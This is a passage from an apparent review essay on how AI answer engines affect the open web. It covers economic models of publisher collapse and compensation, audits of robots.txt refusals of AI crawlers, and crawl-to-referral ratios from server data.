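The first part is renewal, which occurs at the rate n(e) = π · r · (1 − e) · μ(e), where π is how much content publishers produce per unit of revenue and μ(e) is the combined quality of the publishers that are still open. Extraction reduces renewal in two ways: open publishers earn less, and the best ones eventually leave and take their revenue with them.

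The second part is decay, as pages go out of date. Its rate is λ(e) = λ(0) + δe. Peyronnet assumes that extraction speeds up decay because publishers move from lasting articles, which an engine can easily summarise, to things like live data. The symbol δ, which was the discount factor in the previous section, here measures how strongly decay responds to extraction.

If renewal is faster than decay, the open web settles at a stable size, K(1 − λ/n). The collapse threshold, e*, is the extraction rate at which the two are equal. Above it the open web shrinks towards nothing. With π = 1 and both λ(0) and δ at 0.05, the example continues like this:

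| Extraction rate | Publishers still open | Mean quality of open sites | Renewal rate | Decay rate | Final size of the open web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 90% of K |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.065 | 81% of K |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 60% of K |
| 0.65 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.083 | 26% of K |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.090 | nothing |

Collapse begins near e = 0.68. The final size of the open web declines gradually until the first publishers close, then very steeply. Between e = 0.60 and e = 0.65, the best fifth of publishers leave. They account for more than a third of the combined quality that supports new pages, so the web's final size falls by more than half.

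"Collapse" here means that crawlers run out of open pages. A newspaper that closes its pages to crawlers still publishes for its subscribers. The equations may make recovery look easier than it would be. In them, if e fell below the threshold again, the open web would grow back from almost nothing to its full stable size, with the old publishers reopening as soon as it paid them to. Real publishers that have dismissed their staff or built a subscription business may not reopen so easily.

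### Short-sighted engines and competing engines

At any moment, the engine's payoff is the extraction rate times the mean quality of open publishers times N. A short-sighted engine maximises this payoff without considering how N will change. It always raises extraction at least to the opt-out threshold, because until then taking more causes it no immediate loss.

In the example, a short-sighted engine stops at 0.6 because its answers would get worse if good publishers left. The open web survives at 60% of K, but only because publishers turn revenue into content efficiently. If π were 0.3 instead of 1, collapse would begin at 0.5. The engine would still choose 0.6, so the open web would collapse even if no site refused.

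A patient engine, which maximizes its long-run average payoff, would choose about 0.57 in the example. Peyronnet proves that such an engine always stays below the collapse threshold, because it needs pages to answer from.

This protection weakens when several engines share the same web. If one of five equal engines holds back, it alone gives less complete answers, but the pages that survive as a result serve all five, so it gets only a fifth of the benefit. With m equal engines, it gets 1/m. Economists know the same problem from fisheries, where each boat gains from its own catch but all boats are left with fewer fish.

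Peyronnet's theorem on competition needs an extra condition, which is that each further unit of extraction destroys at least as much value as the last. The example above narrowly fails it. Peyronnet's own numerical case meets it, with κ = 0.3, π = 1.2, δ = 0.1 and a collapse threshold of about 0.738. The extraction rates below come from that case, and the earnings follow from its formulas:

| Number of patient engines | Extraction rate each chooses | Combined earnings, compared with one engine |
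|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.615 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.690 | 74% |
| 6 to 17 | 0.700 | 69% |
| 50 | 0.724 | 28% |

Patient competitors approach the threshold without crossing it, and their combined earnings shrink towards zero. The rate pauses at 0.70 because the best publishers would start to leave at that point.

In a worse equilibrium, every engine takes everything, the open web dies, and all of them earn nothing in the long run. With four or more engines in Peyronnet's case, no engine can prevent this alone. If one of four dropped its rate to zero, the average would still be 0.75, above the threshold, so it would gain nothing. All four would be better off at the shared lower rate, but they would have to switch together.

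Short-sighted competitors reach the same outcome without such bad luck. When there are seven or more of them in the same case, each engine does best by taking everything, whatever the others do.

These results assume that the engines split the queries equally. With unequal shares, Peyronnet notes, concentration matters more than the number of companies. Google handles nearly nine in ten searches, so it has more reason than a small rival to keep the open web alive, because it would keep most of the benefit. But its dominance also leaves publishers with little power to make it do so.

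### What users gain and lose

In Peyronnet's model, a direct answer is worth a to users and a visit to the source is worth a smaller amount, b. So for any fixed set of pages, users prefer more extraction, which is the preference most favourable to AI answers. Peyronnet then asks which extraction rate would serve users best once publishers have had time to respond.

In the same numerical case, if a visit is worth half as much as a direct answer (a = 1, b = 0.5), the best long-run extraction rate is about 0.35 for users, 0.47 for users and the engine together, and 0.54 for a single patient engine. The users' rate is lowest because they lose visits as well as pages, while the engine places no value on visits. If a visit were worth about 79% of an answer or more, users would be best off in the long run with no extraction.

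A user who gives up one direct answer does nothing to save the web. Measuring user satisfaction would not reveal the problem to the engine's operator either. When a test compares two versions of an answer, both drawn from today's pages, the version that takes more from those pages scores higher, even if taking that much would make the web collapse. Google's reply to its critics, that people find search more helpful with AI Overviews, can therefore be true even if the outcome they fear comes about.

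Peyronnet leaves publishers' income out of the welfare sum, and including it would lower the best rate further. But the sum also leaves out people who read closed sites, so it overstates the damage by counting a newspaper that moves behind a paywall as a complete loss.

### How far the assumptions hold

Peyronnet acknowledges that the model's extraction rate, e, combines several things, including the visits an answer replaces and the pressure publishers feel. But the model applies the same rate to every page, and an engine can summarise a pancake recipe more completely than a long investigation. Suppose the engine keeps 0.8 of most pages' value but only 0.5 of the best publisher's. In the first example, that publisher earns 0.5 by staying open and 0.4 by closing, so it stays. The prediction that the best leave first could then fail, and only counts of which sites refuse can help settle whether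 it does.

The model also has only one kind of crawler, and a publisher that blocks it loses all its income from search. The model therefore fits the decision whether to block Googlebot much better than the decision whether to block GPTBot.

The model assumes that refusals always work. If crawlers evaded them and a closed publisher lost some subscribers because its articles leaked, ω might fall from 0.6 to 0.5. In the first example, publishers would then start to close at 0.7 instead of 0.6, and collapse would begin near 0.74 instead of 0.68. Leaky refusals thus appear to help the open web, but only because closing has become a worse option for publishers, so the size of the open web is a poor guide to how well its publishers are doing.

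Stored copies matter more. In the model, an engine that drives out good publishers loses quality at once, because its answers are only as good as the sites still open. That changes if the engine keeps usable copies of everything it has read. In the first example, an engine that restrains itself at 0.57 earns about 0.18 per period. One that takes everything would start at about 0.32, and its earnings would fall by a tenth each period as the copies went out of date. A perfectly patient engine would still prefer restraint, but one with a discount factor below about 0.88 would do better by taking everything. Peyronnet's reassuring result about patient engines therefore depends on a degree of patience that few companies have, and stored copies weaken restraint here just as they do in the grim-trigger condition.

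### Seven ways to avoid collapse

Peyronnet proposes seven "survival mechanisms":

| Mechanism | How it works | Who has to act | What it changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral floor | The engine commits publicly to a minimum number of visits per page crawled | Engine | Lowers e |
| Teaser answer | The engine answers the question but leaves the full data behind the link | Engine | Lowers e |
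| Paid crawling | The engine pays the publisher's price for each request | Engine and publisher | Keeps good publishers open longer |
| Flow-indexed licence | The engine pays in proportion to new content | Engine and publisher | Raises renewal |
| Attribution payments | The engine divides a small payment among the sources of each answer | Engine and publishers | Raises publishers' revenue |
| Collective bargaining | Publishers negotiate, and can refuse, as a group | Publishers | Raises their bargaining power |
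| Enforceable usage signal | Sites state their terms in a machine-readable file with legal force | Regulator | Adds access on conditions |

An engine can adopt the referral floor without anyone else's agreement, which is why Peyronnet calls it the simplest option. Under the theorem on competition, however, an engine has little reason to adopt it alone, because its rivals would share the benefit. Engines have a strong reason to adopt it as a group, because five engines that cut their rate from 0.690 to 0.537 would together earn about 35% more.

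Payments keep publishers in business but do not remove this problem, because each engine still gains by taking more from pages that the others help to preserve. Peyronnet therefore recommends combining payments with lower extraction. Paying per request rewards quality only if engines can estimate what a page is worth and refuse to pay more. The licence for new content is better targeted, since engines need new pages to keep their answers current.

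The Shapley value is the standard method for setting attribution payments. It pays each source for its average improvement to the answer, across every order in which the sources could be added. A publisher whose article only repeats three others would get little.

If the enforceable signal only made refusal easier, it would bring collapse closer. Halving κ in the first example, from 0.2 to 0.1, lowers the opt-out threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 and the collapse threshold from about 0.68 to 0.57. The signal helps if it lets publishers allow access on conditions, such as a price or a citation, instead of only opening or closing their pages. Peyronnet's equations do not yet include that option.

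### Why creators might share at a loss

In Keinan and Ben-Porat's *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025), publishers do get paid for access. The model has a platform, such as a video site, that hosts creators and also runs an AI system. Each creator decides how good its content will be and whether the AI may use it. The platform announces in advance that it will pay a share ρ of its AI revenue to the creators who agree, in proportion to what they contribute.

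A creator gains by sharing if ρ is higher than

its own quality / (all creators' quality + α × the quality that others share),

where α measures how well the AI turns shared content into something that competes for attention. Large creators need a higher ρ, because a stronger AI takes more attention away from them. Suppose one creator has a quality of 10 and ten others have a quality of 1 each. If nobody else shares, the large one wants more than 50% of AI revenue, while each small one will accept anything above 5%. Each creator who shares also lowers the bar for the rest, so agreement can spread.

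The authors compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, and a small calculation from their formulas shows why. Take ten creators of equal quality, with α = 0.5 and ρ = 20%, and hold their content and the platform's traffic fixed. The figures are shares of the platform's total revenue:

| | A creator who shares gets | A creator who withholds gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | – | 10.0% |
| One shares | 10.5% | 9.5% |
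| Nine share | 7.6% | 6.9% |
| All share | 7.3% | – |

Each creator is always better off sharing, but when all ten share, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. The platform keeps the remaining 27%. In this calculation, creators get their original 10% back only if the platform passes on all its AI revenue.

Keinan and Ben-Porat focus on full-sharing equilibria, in which every creator agrees to share and none could gain by changing either quality or consent. When ρ is 100%, exactly one such equilibrium always exists. If there are enough creators with broadly similar costs, even a very small ρ is sufficient. Keinan and Ben-Porat find these equilibria attractive because the platform uses nothing without permission. Judging by the table, though, a developer could truthfully report that every site had agreed to its terms even if those terms had made all of them poorer.

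A low ρ also has a drawback for the platform, because creators with identical costs produce less when ρ is lower. In simulations, a platform with a powerful AI could get all creators to share for less, but it earned the most by paying more because it needed new content. A platform with a weak AI earned the most by paying close to the minimum.

In an extension of the model, the AI already holds copies of older content. Creators are then more willing to contribute their current content, because the AI will compete with them anyway. If the AI in the ten-creator example starts with as much old content as all ten creators have now, the share needed to persuade the first creator falls from 10% to 4%. A developer that has already copied a great deal can therefore get creators' consent for a smaller share.

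The arrangement works because the platform commits to a share ρ before creators decide, knows what each creator contributes, and plays only once. The web lacks much of this, and a website dealing with an AI developer usually has no announced share to respond to.

### Which payment rules are stable

Even a generous payment can fail if the rule for dividing it is bad. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators who use AI tools that draw on other creators' work. One creator's effort then improves everyone's output, so each is tempted to let the others do the work.

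Two familiar rules for allocating attention are to give it all to the best item or to divide it in proportion to quality. Under either rule, there are cases in which no set of choices is stable, because some creator always wants to change their level of effort. The paper proposes giving each creator a fixed maximum share, multiplied by the quality of their own work, so that a rival's success doesn't reduce it. Since better work by others also makes a creator's own effort more productive, creators have reason to raise their effort together. The paper proves that this rule always has a stable outcome that is at least as good for every creator as any other stable outcome.

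But the platform has to choose the shares, and finding the best ones is computationally hard in general. It must also be willing to leave some attention unassigned when quality is low.

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) asks how a platform can reward human work that it can't distinguish from AI output. Creators either make something by hand, at a cost, or use a free AI tool that gives them little control over the result. The tool produces too much content in some niches and too little in others, so items in the underserved niches earn more. The platform can therefore reward human work without an AI detector by paying a fixed bonus for any item whose revenue passes a threshold. As the platform lowers the threshold and adjusts the bonus to match, the mix of content moves closer to what people want and the platform's revenue rises, though it must weigh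 this gain against the cost of the bonuses.

If the bonus is too large, there is no equilibrium. All creators in a niche work by hand until it becomes so crowded that revenue drops below the threshold, and then they all switch back to AI. Some AI content remains whatever the size of the bonus. Chaimanowong's model covers one platform and its creators, not crawlers, but it suggests that developers should be wary of paying websites by the page, because that would reward sites for publishing large amounts of machine-written text.

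Publishers also benefit from citations, and can rewrite their pages to win them. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who keep adjusting their pages as long as they gain by it, but who lose something by moving away from what they originally wanted to write. If the engine cites only the page closest to its answer, the adjustments may never end. In simulations with five publishers, the pages almost never settled within 1,000 rounds.

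The process provably always settles if the engine uses every publisher's page to write the answer and credit rises linearly with how relevant a page is compared with the others. The guarantee no longer holds if the engine uses only some of the pages, even with the same credit formula. Current AI search systems typically retrieve just a few pages, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

In many of the simulations, readers got more relevant answers and citations under the winner-takes-all rule than under the stable one, but publishers did worse. The simulations represent pages as points on a square, so the results are weak evidence of how much real publishers would rewrite. Still, they give a reason to doubt that citations alone will produce a settled exchange.

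### A model in which AI improves what people contribute

In all these models, creators have a reason to cut back when AI takes their audience or reuses their work. The effect is starkest in *Market Design for AI* (2026), where creators make no effort if an AI firm is allowed to take their work without paying. If the firm does pay, it can use its power as a dominant buyer to offer less than good work requires.

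In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. His model is based on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions without pay. A contributor who sees a question can answer it, which takes effort, or leave it for somebody else. Contributors benefit a little whenever anyone answers, because they care about the site being useful. They get an extra reward, u, such as reputation or satisfaction, for answering the question themselves. Many questions go unanswered for a while because each contributor hopes someone else will answer.

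Now an AI system trained on the site takes over the easy questions. The remaining questions are harder, so a contributor who skips one can be less confident that someone else will answer it. Contributors therefore take on questions they would previously have left to others.

As an invented example, suppose contributors' personal costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the common cost of answering is 0.5, the benefit from anyone's answer is 0.9, u is 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Without AI, people answer if their personal cost is below about 0.16. If AI handles everything below 0.10, people answer up to about 0.22. They write fewer but harder answers, and people and AI together answer more questions than people did alone. Gans concludes that training AI on contributions is unlikely to stop people from contributing.

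Gans's model makes the crucial assumption that the reward for contributing, u, stays the same however many people stop visiting the site because of AI. In Peyronnet's model, visits pay for new pages, so every visit the engine keeps reduces what publishers can write. Peyronnet points out this difference and also notes that good publishers in his model can leave the commons for something better, an option Gans's contributors don't have.

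Gans acknowledges that a site that relies on advertising might lose so much traffic that it can't pay its fixed costs, and AI companies might then have to help fund it. The reward could also fall if fewer visitors are there to award reputation points, or if people dislike working for free for a commercial AI company. In the numbers above, people and AI together would cover more than people did alone until u dropped from 0.3 to about 0.09, so the result can survive a moderate loss of motivation but not the loss of most of it.

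An AI company could not easily fix such a loss by paying for answers, either. If it pays, each contributor knows that others will answer sooner, which makes waiting attractive again. Gans finds that the company would not pay for some worthwhile answers.

His model fits people who write to solve a problem or impress their colleagues, as long as someone else keeps the site running, but it doesn't fit newspapers. Many hobbyists fall in between because they write unpaid but partly to be read. If readers get the answer elsewhere, a hobbyist's u falls with each lost visit, much as a publisher's revenue does.

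## Counts of the sites that refuse AI crawlers

Peyronnet's model predicts that the best publishers close their sites first, and the crawling game suggests that refusals achieve little unless sites with similar pages refuse together. Researchers can check both ideas because robots.txt files are public, and they have read millions of them. Their estimates of the share of sites that refuse AI crawlers range from under 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because they chose different sites and defined refusal differently.

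### How an audit works

An auditor makes a list of sites, downloads each site's robots.txt, works out which rule applies to each AI crawler, and counts the refusals.

A count of refusals depends most on which list of sites it starts from. Many auditors use rankings of popular sites, which leave out nearly all small ones. Others use the sites in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies much of the web and gives the copies away, often to AI developers. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it tend to drop off the list. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured the effect in Slovakia, where the domain registry publishes every registered name. Of the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list, 2.9% opted out of AI training, compared with 4.3% in a random sample from the registry, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third.

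Editing robots.txt overwrites the old version, so auditors need archives to see past rules. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) collected monthly copies from the Internet Archive for January 2016 to April 2024. They left out sites that the archive had no copy of.

Auditors also differ in how they define refusal. Longpre and colleagues call a site fully restricted if it closes all its pages to at least one crawler on their list, which covers five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They therefore count a site that refuses only OpenAI the same as one that refuses every crawler.

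Some auditors also count general rules that shut out all crawlers without naming any. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* covers 11,100 popular pages. Only 12.7% of the sites named an AI crawler in a refusal, and Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, reached "four in 10" by adding another 27.2% that had a general rule. The 27.2% looks too high, since a popular site that shut out all crawlers would usually disappear from search results too. Thunderbit, another scraping company, found that 20.3% of the 7,248 readable sites in the top 10,000 refused an AI crawler, and 17.0% did so with a rule aimed at AI, which leaves only about 3% for general rules.

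An auditor can count sites or text. A count of sites gives a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper. Longpre and colleagues also counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process, which gives more weight to sites that supply more training text.

### The first year of refusals

Longpre and colleagues audited about 14,000 sites behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 of them supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of sites found in all three datasets. In the year to April 2024, sites that had supplied about 5% of all tokens in C4 began refusing crawlers. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share was 28%. Of the top 2,000 sites, 26.5% refused a crawler, compared with 3.4% of the random sample.

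These refusals limited only what developers could collect from then on. They didn't change C4, which consists of pages that Common Crawl copied in April 2019. They also affected some developers more than others. Sites that refused OpenAI had supplied 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for sites that refused Anthropic, 9.8% for those that refused Google's AI training and 4.1% for those that refused Meta.

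Terms of service looked much stricter than robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms forbade crawling or AI use had supplied 45% of C4's tokens, but Lawenda found opt-outs in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of five European countries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Longpre and colleagues included general bans on crawling and gave large sites more weight, whereas Lawenda looked only for statements about AI training or text and data mining, in a sample of mostly small sites. Few crawlers read such terms, though a court might enforce them.

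Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with a rule for GPTBot in August 2023, the month OpenAI published the crawler's name, and 578,000 by November. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, followed reputable news sites over a longer period, using archived robots.txt files from six dates. The table shows the percentage of those sites that closed all their pages to each crawler. A dash means the crawler was not among the ten most often refused.

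| | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Sept 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 16 | 45 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 5 | 33 | 41 | 43 | 48 | 48 |
| Google-Extended | – | 31 | 39 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | – | – | 7 | 17 | 38 | 42 |

The share of sites refusing GPTBot stopped rising in May 2024, at just over half. The share refusing at least one AI crawler grew only from 50% in January 2024 to nearly 60% in May 2025, so most of the later growth in refusals came from owners who had already refused one developer and then refused others.

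A few owners seem to have reacted to a particular crawler's behaviour. In July 2024, 26 reputable news sites that had given the AI search company Perplexity partial access closed all their pages to its crawler. The month before, news reports had accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt. The closures fit the trigger strategies of repeated games, though 26 sites is a small number and some may share an owner.

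### Which sites refuse

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) read the files of the million most visited sites in September 2025. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) studied software and finance companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 news publishers, and BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* covers the largest news sites in the US and the UK. Lawenda's audit covers 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

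| Sites | Date | What they refuse | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites (Lawenda) | Oct 2026 | AI training, by any signal | 0.7% |
| Start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | Oct 2026 | Any training crawler | 3.2% |
| Czech sites (Lawenda) | Oct 2026 | AI training, by any signal | 3.8% |
| Shopping sites in the top million (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Sept 2025 | GPTBot | 4.0% |
| Top million sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Sept 2025 | GPTBot | 10.6% |
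| Top thousand sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Sept 2025 | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| News outlets (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Sept 2025 | GPTBot | 34.2% |
| News publishers (IPTC) | Nov 2026 | GPTBot | 38.1% |
| Largest US and UK news sites (BuzzStream) | 2025 | Any training crawler | 79% |

Much of the difference depends on what a site's text is for. A newspaper sells its text, or sells advertising beside it, so an AI answer based on that text can replace the product. A shop or a software start-up publishes pages so that people will find it, and may want chatbots to repeat them. Zyte found that 64% of newspapers refused at least one AI crawler by name, but only 2–3% of transport and utility companies did.

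Popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often partly because more of them are news sites. News sites made up half of the top 2,000 sites in the audit by Longpre and colleagues but only 5% of the random sample. Lawenda found that sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country. Popular sites may also have more to protect, or may have staff to maintain robots.txt.

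The share of news publishers refusing GPTBot was 53% in May 2025 and 38% in November 2026, but these figures don't show a decline because IPTC looked at different publishers. IPTC kept in its count the publishers that had refused its own crawler, since dropping them would have removed the ones most likely to refuse AI crawlers.

Some of these refusals have nothing to do with AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of the top million sites also blocked Googlebot from their front page. If those sites refuse all crawlers, only about 6.6% of the million singled out GPTBot.

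### Which crawlers they refuse

Owners are much harder on training crawlers than on crawlers that might bring visitors. IPTC's table, as it stood on 24 November 2026, includes:

| Crawler | What it collects pages for | News publishers that refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Public archive, often used for training | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | Training OpenAI's models | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Training Anthropic's models | 37.5% |
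| Google-Extended (a request, not a crawler) | Training Google's models | 29.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | Answering a ChatGPT user | 24.8% |
| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT's search index | 20.0% |
| bingbot | Microsoft's search and AI | 1.2% |

As the figure for bingbot shows, few publishers will give up search visits to keep their pages out of AI answers. Some start-ups also refuse crawlers used for training but not those used for search. In the sample studied by Mehri and colleagues, 18 of 569 sites refused a training crawler, and 15 of those 18 refused none of the AI search crawlers. The company behind the study sells measurements of businesses' visibility in AI answers, but it set its counting rules before collecting the data.

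It is harder to explain why some sites don't refuse Google-Extended, because refusing it does not remove a site from Google's search results. Their owners may not trust that, or may not want to risk offending Google. According to Search Engine Journal, BuzzStream found that 58% of the large US news sites refused it, but only 29% of the UK ones.

Licences also affect these rates. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Le Monde and others allowed crawlers from OpenAI, which had signed deals with news publishers, but refused those of its competitors.

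Some sites refuse the wrong crawler names. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but did not refuse the company's real crawler, ClaudeBot. In IPTC's table, 34.2% of publishers still list "anthropic-ai", although most of them probably list ClaudeBot too.

Even many news publishers don't refuse AI crawlers, so publishers with similar news are not refusing them together. Half of the publishers in IPTC's table refuse none of the 63 crawlers it tracks, and about a quarter refuse more than 20. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*, which surveys 1,000 large publishers, reports that their rules cover 21% of known AI scrapers on average.

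### Lists of approved crawlers

In 2026 several large publishers stopped trying to name every crawler they didn't want. They refuse all crawlers by default and list the few that may enter. A minimal version of such a file is:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Some publishers now block every bot they have not approved, which reverses the old convention that a crawler may enter unless the owner objects. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that both publishers made the change in May 2026. Time admits about 70 bots, including some that its own site needs to work. Reuters admits a bot if it offers a "fair value exchange", which can mean a licence, visits, help in running the site, or advertising income. The Atlantic and People Inc. had made similar changes earlier.

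Dow Jones also switched to disallowing bots by default in May (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The Wall Street Journal's list has more than 60 names. Three belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with the Journal's parent company, News Corp. A Dow Jones executive said the new default makes clear that other companies "must negotiate and partner directly with us".

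The new default covers crawlers that a publisher has never heard of. When People Inc. adopted it, the number of bots it blocked rose from about 2,100, all named, to more than 30,000. People Inc. enforces the default with network blocking. Reuters relies on robots.txt and accepts that many bots will ignore it, but hopes the refusal will lead the operators of others to negotiate.

Reuters seems to have lost little by refusing bots. It had monitored them for two years to learn which it could refuse without losing income, and a month after the change it reported no fall in traffic. Serving fewer bots saved almost enough to pay for its bot-blocking service. But Reuters still admits Google and Bing, so its experience doesn't show what a site would lose by refusing a mixed-use crawler.

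About 2% of the 1,000 publishers that Known Agents tracks now refuse all bots by default. Many of these publishers belong to News Corp, so they represent fewer separate decisions. If the practice spreads, new search engines and archives will start out blocked along with AI developers, however well they behave.

Lawenda does not count a rule that shuts out all crawlers as an AI opt-out, because the rule does not mention AI use. A publisher that replaced a long list of refused AI crawlers with a short list of approved ones could therefore drop out of such a count even though it had become stricter.

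### Do better sources close first?

Among news sites, the more reliable ones refuse AI crawlers more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers judge news outlets. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The reputable sites also acted earlier, with 23% refusing an AI crawler by September 2023, compared with 4.6% of misinformation sites.

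Both studies take their ratings from the same website, so they are not fully independent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured political balance without those ratings, using earlier data on which sites registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. Of the sites that both groups shared, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the sites that mostly one group shared. In September 2022, before the large AI developers offered separate opt-outs, the two kinds of site had refused CCBot at almost the same rate. A politically balanced audience does not necessarily mean that a site is of high quality.

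For its *AI crawler block index*, HasData, a company that sells scraping tools, put ten questions to Google's AI Mode in July 2026. Its sample included 52 of the cited sites, and more than half of those refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 15% of the whole sample. Sites that Google's AI cites may therefore be more likely than most to refuse, but ten questions are too few to estimate how much more likely.

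The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much narrower in network blocking than in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's front page under the name ClaudeBot, and about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. When they counted only sites that blocked both ClaudeBot and "anthropic-ai", the figures were 16.9% for reputable sites and 9.8% for misinformation sites. Only one of the misinformation sites that blocked both names also refused them in robots.txt. Some of these blocks may come from security services whose settings the site's owner never changed.

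The pattern fits the order in which sites close in Peyronnet's model, but closing in that model means giving up search visits, which hardly any publisher has done. Refusing GPTBot is a much smaller sacrifice. A respected newspaper can hope that refusing will lead to a licence, while an obscure site has little to sell. A site that exists to spread a political message may even want AI models to learn from it. So the fact that better news sources refuse training first doesn't show that they would also leave search first.

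### Who decided, and why

A robots.txt file also doesn't show who chose its rules. Many owners use one written by the company that hosts their site or shop. Lawenda compared files with these companies' standard versions and found that the defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

The Czech Republic has the highest opt-out rate, 3.8%, mostly because of Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Between August and September 2026, a line refusing AI training appeared in the files of nearly all the Shoptet shops that Lawenda checked in archives. Without Shoptet's setting, the Czech rate would be about 0.8%. A single software update may have added this refusal to thousands of shops without any action by their owners.

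Across the companies in the study, a refusal appeared on 60% to 95% of customers' sites when it was on by default, and on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Some shopkeepers may well agree with the default, and only about 1% of Shoptet shops had a line permitting every use. But most owners have probably never seen the setting, so neither a default refusal nor a missing one is good evidence of whether they want AI developers to have their pages.

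Even a deliberate refusal can have several motives. An SEO director at The Telegraph told BuzzStream that publishers refuse AI crawlers because "there's almost no value exchange". Reuters also wanted licences and lower server costs. Staff at the same company may disagree about blocking. At a publishing conference, an executive told Digiday that their company's search team had asked colleagues not to block AI crawlers because visits from chatbots were rising.

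Site owners can write the same two lines in robots.txt for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different response from developers. A publisher that wants a licence may open its pages for a fee, and one worried about server costs may only need the crawler to slow down. An owner who objects to AI training on principle may refuse any offer.

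## Server records of crawling, visits returned and refusals ignored

Publishers that refuse AI crawlers often say the crawlers bring them too few readers, and some add that the crawlers keep coming after a refusal. A web server's log can help test both complaints because it lists every request for a page, the name the visitor's software gives, and often the site the visitor came from.

Most of the public figures come from Cloudflare, which publishes statistics on its Cloudflare Radar site about the traffic it carries. Cloudflare sells blocking and payment tools, so it gains customers when publishers think the exchange is unfair.

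### How to calculate the ratio

The crawl-to-refer ratio is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit its services send back. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* (Belson and Rhea) explains how Cloudflare calculates it. Cloudflare counts requests for HTML files, which hold a page's text, and leaves out images and scripts. It adds up the requests from all the crawlers a company runs, whatever their purpose. It counts visits using the referrer, a line that a browser usually sends to a site to show where the reader found the link.

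Suppose that in one week GPTBot fetches 900 pages from a site, OpenAI's search crawler fetches 60, and ChatGPT-User fetches 240. The log also has three visits with chatgpt.com as the referrer. The ratio is

(900 + 60 + 240) / 3 = 400,

or 400 to 1. Now suppose that nine other people followed links in ChatGPT's phone app, which sent no referrer. With them included, the ratio is 1,200 / 12, or 100 to 1. If the owner also leaves out the training crawler, which has no way to send visitors, it is 300 / 12, or 25 to 1. All three figures describe the same week.

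### How the ratios have changed

Each figure below is the number of pages crawled per visit returned. The 2025 figures come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). The 2026 figures come from *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) by SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools and downloaded the data from Radar.

| | Jan 2025 | July 2025 | Jan 2026 | July 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
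| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In November 2026 Anthropic's ratio was 486 and Perplexity's was 4,512, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

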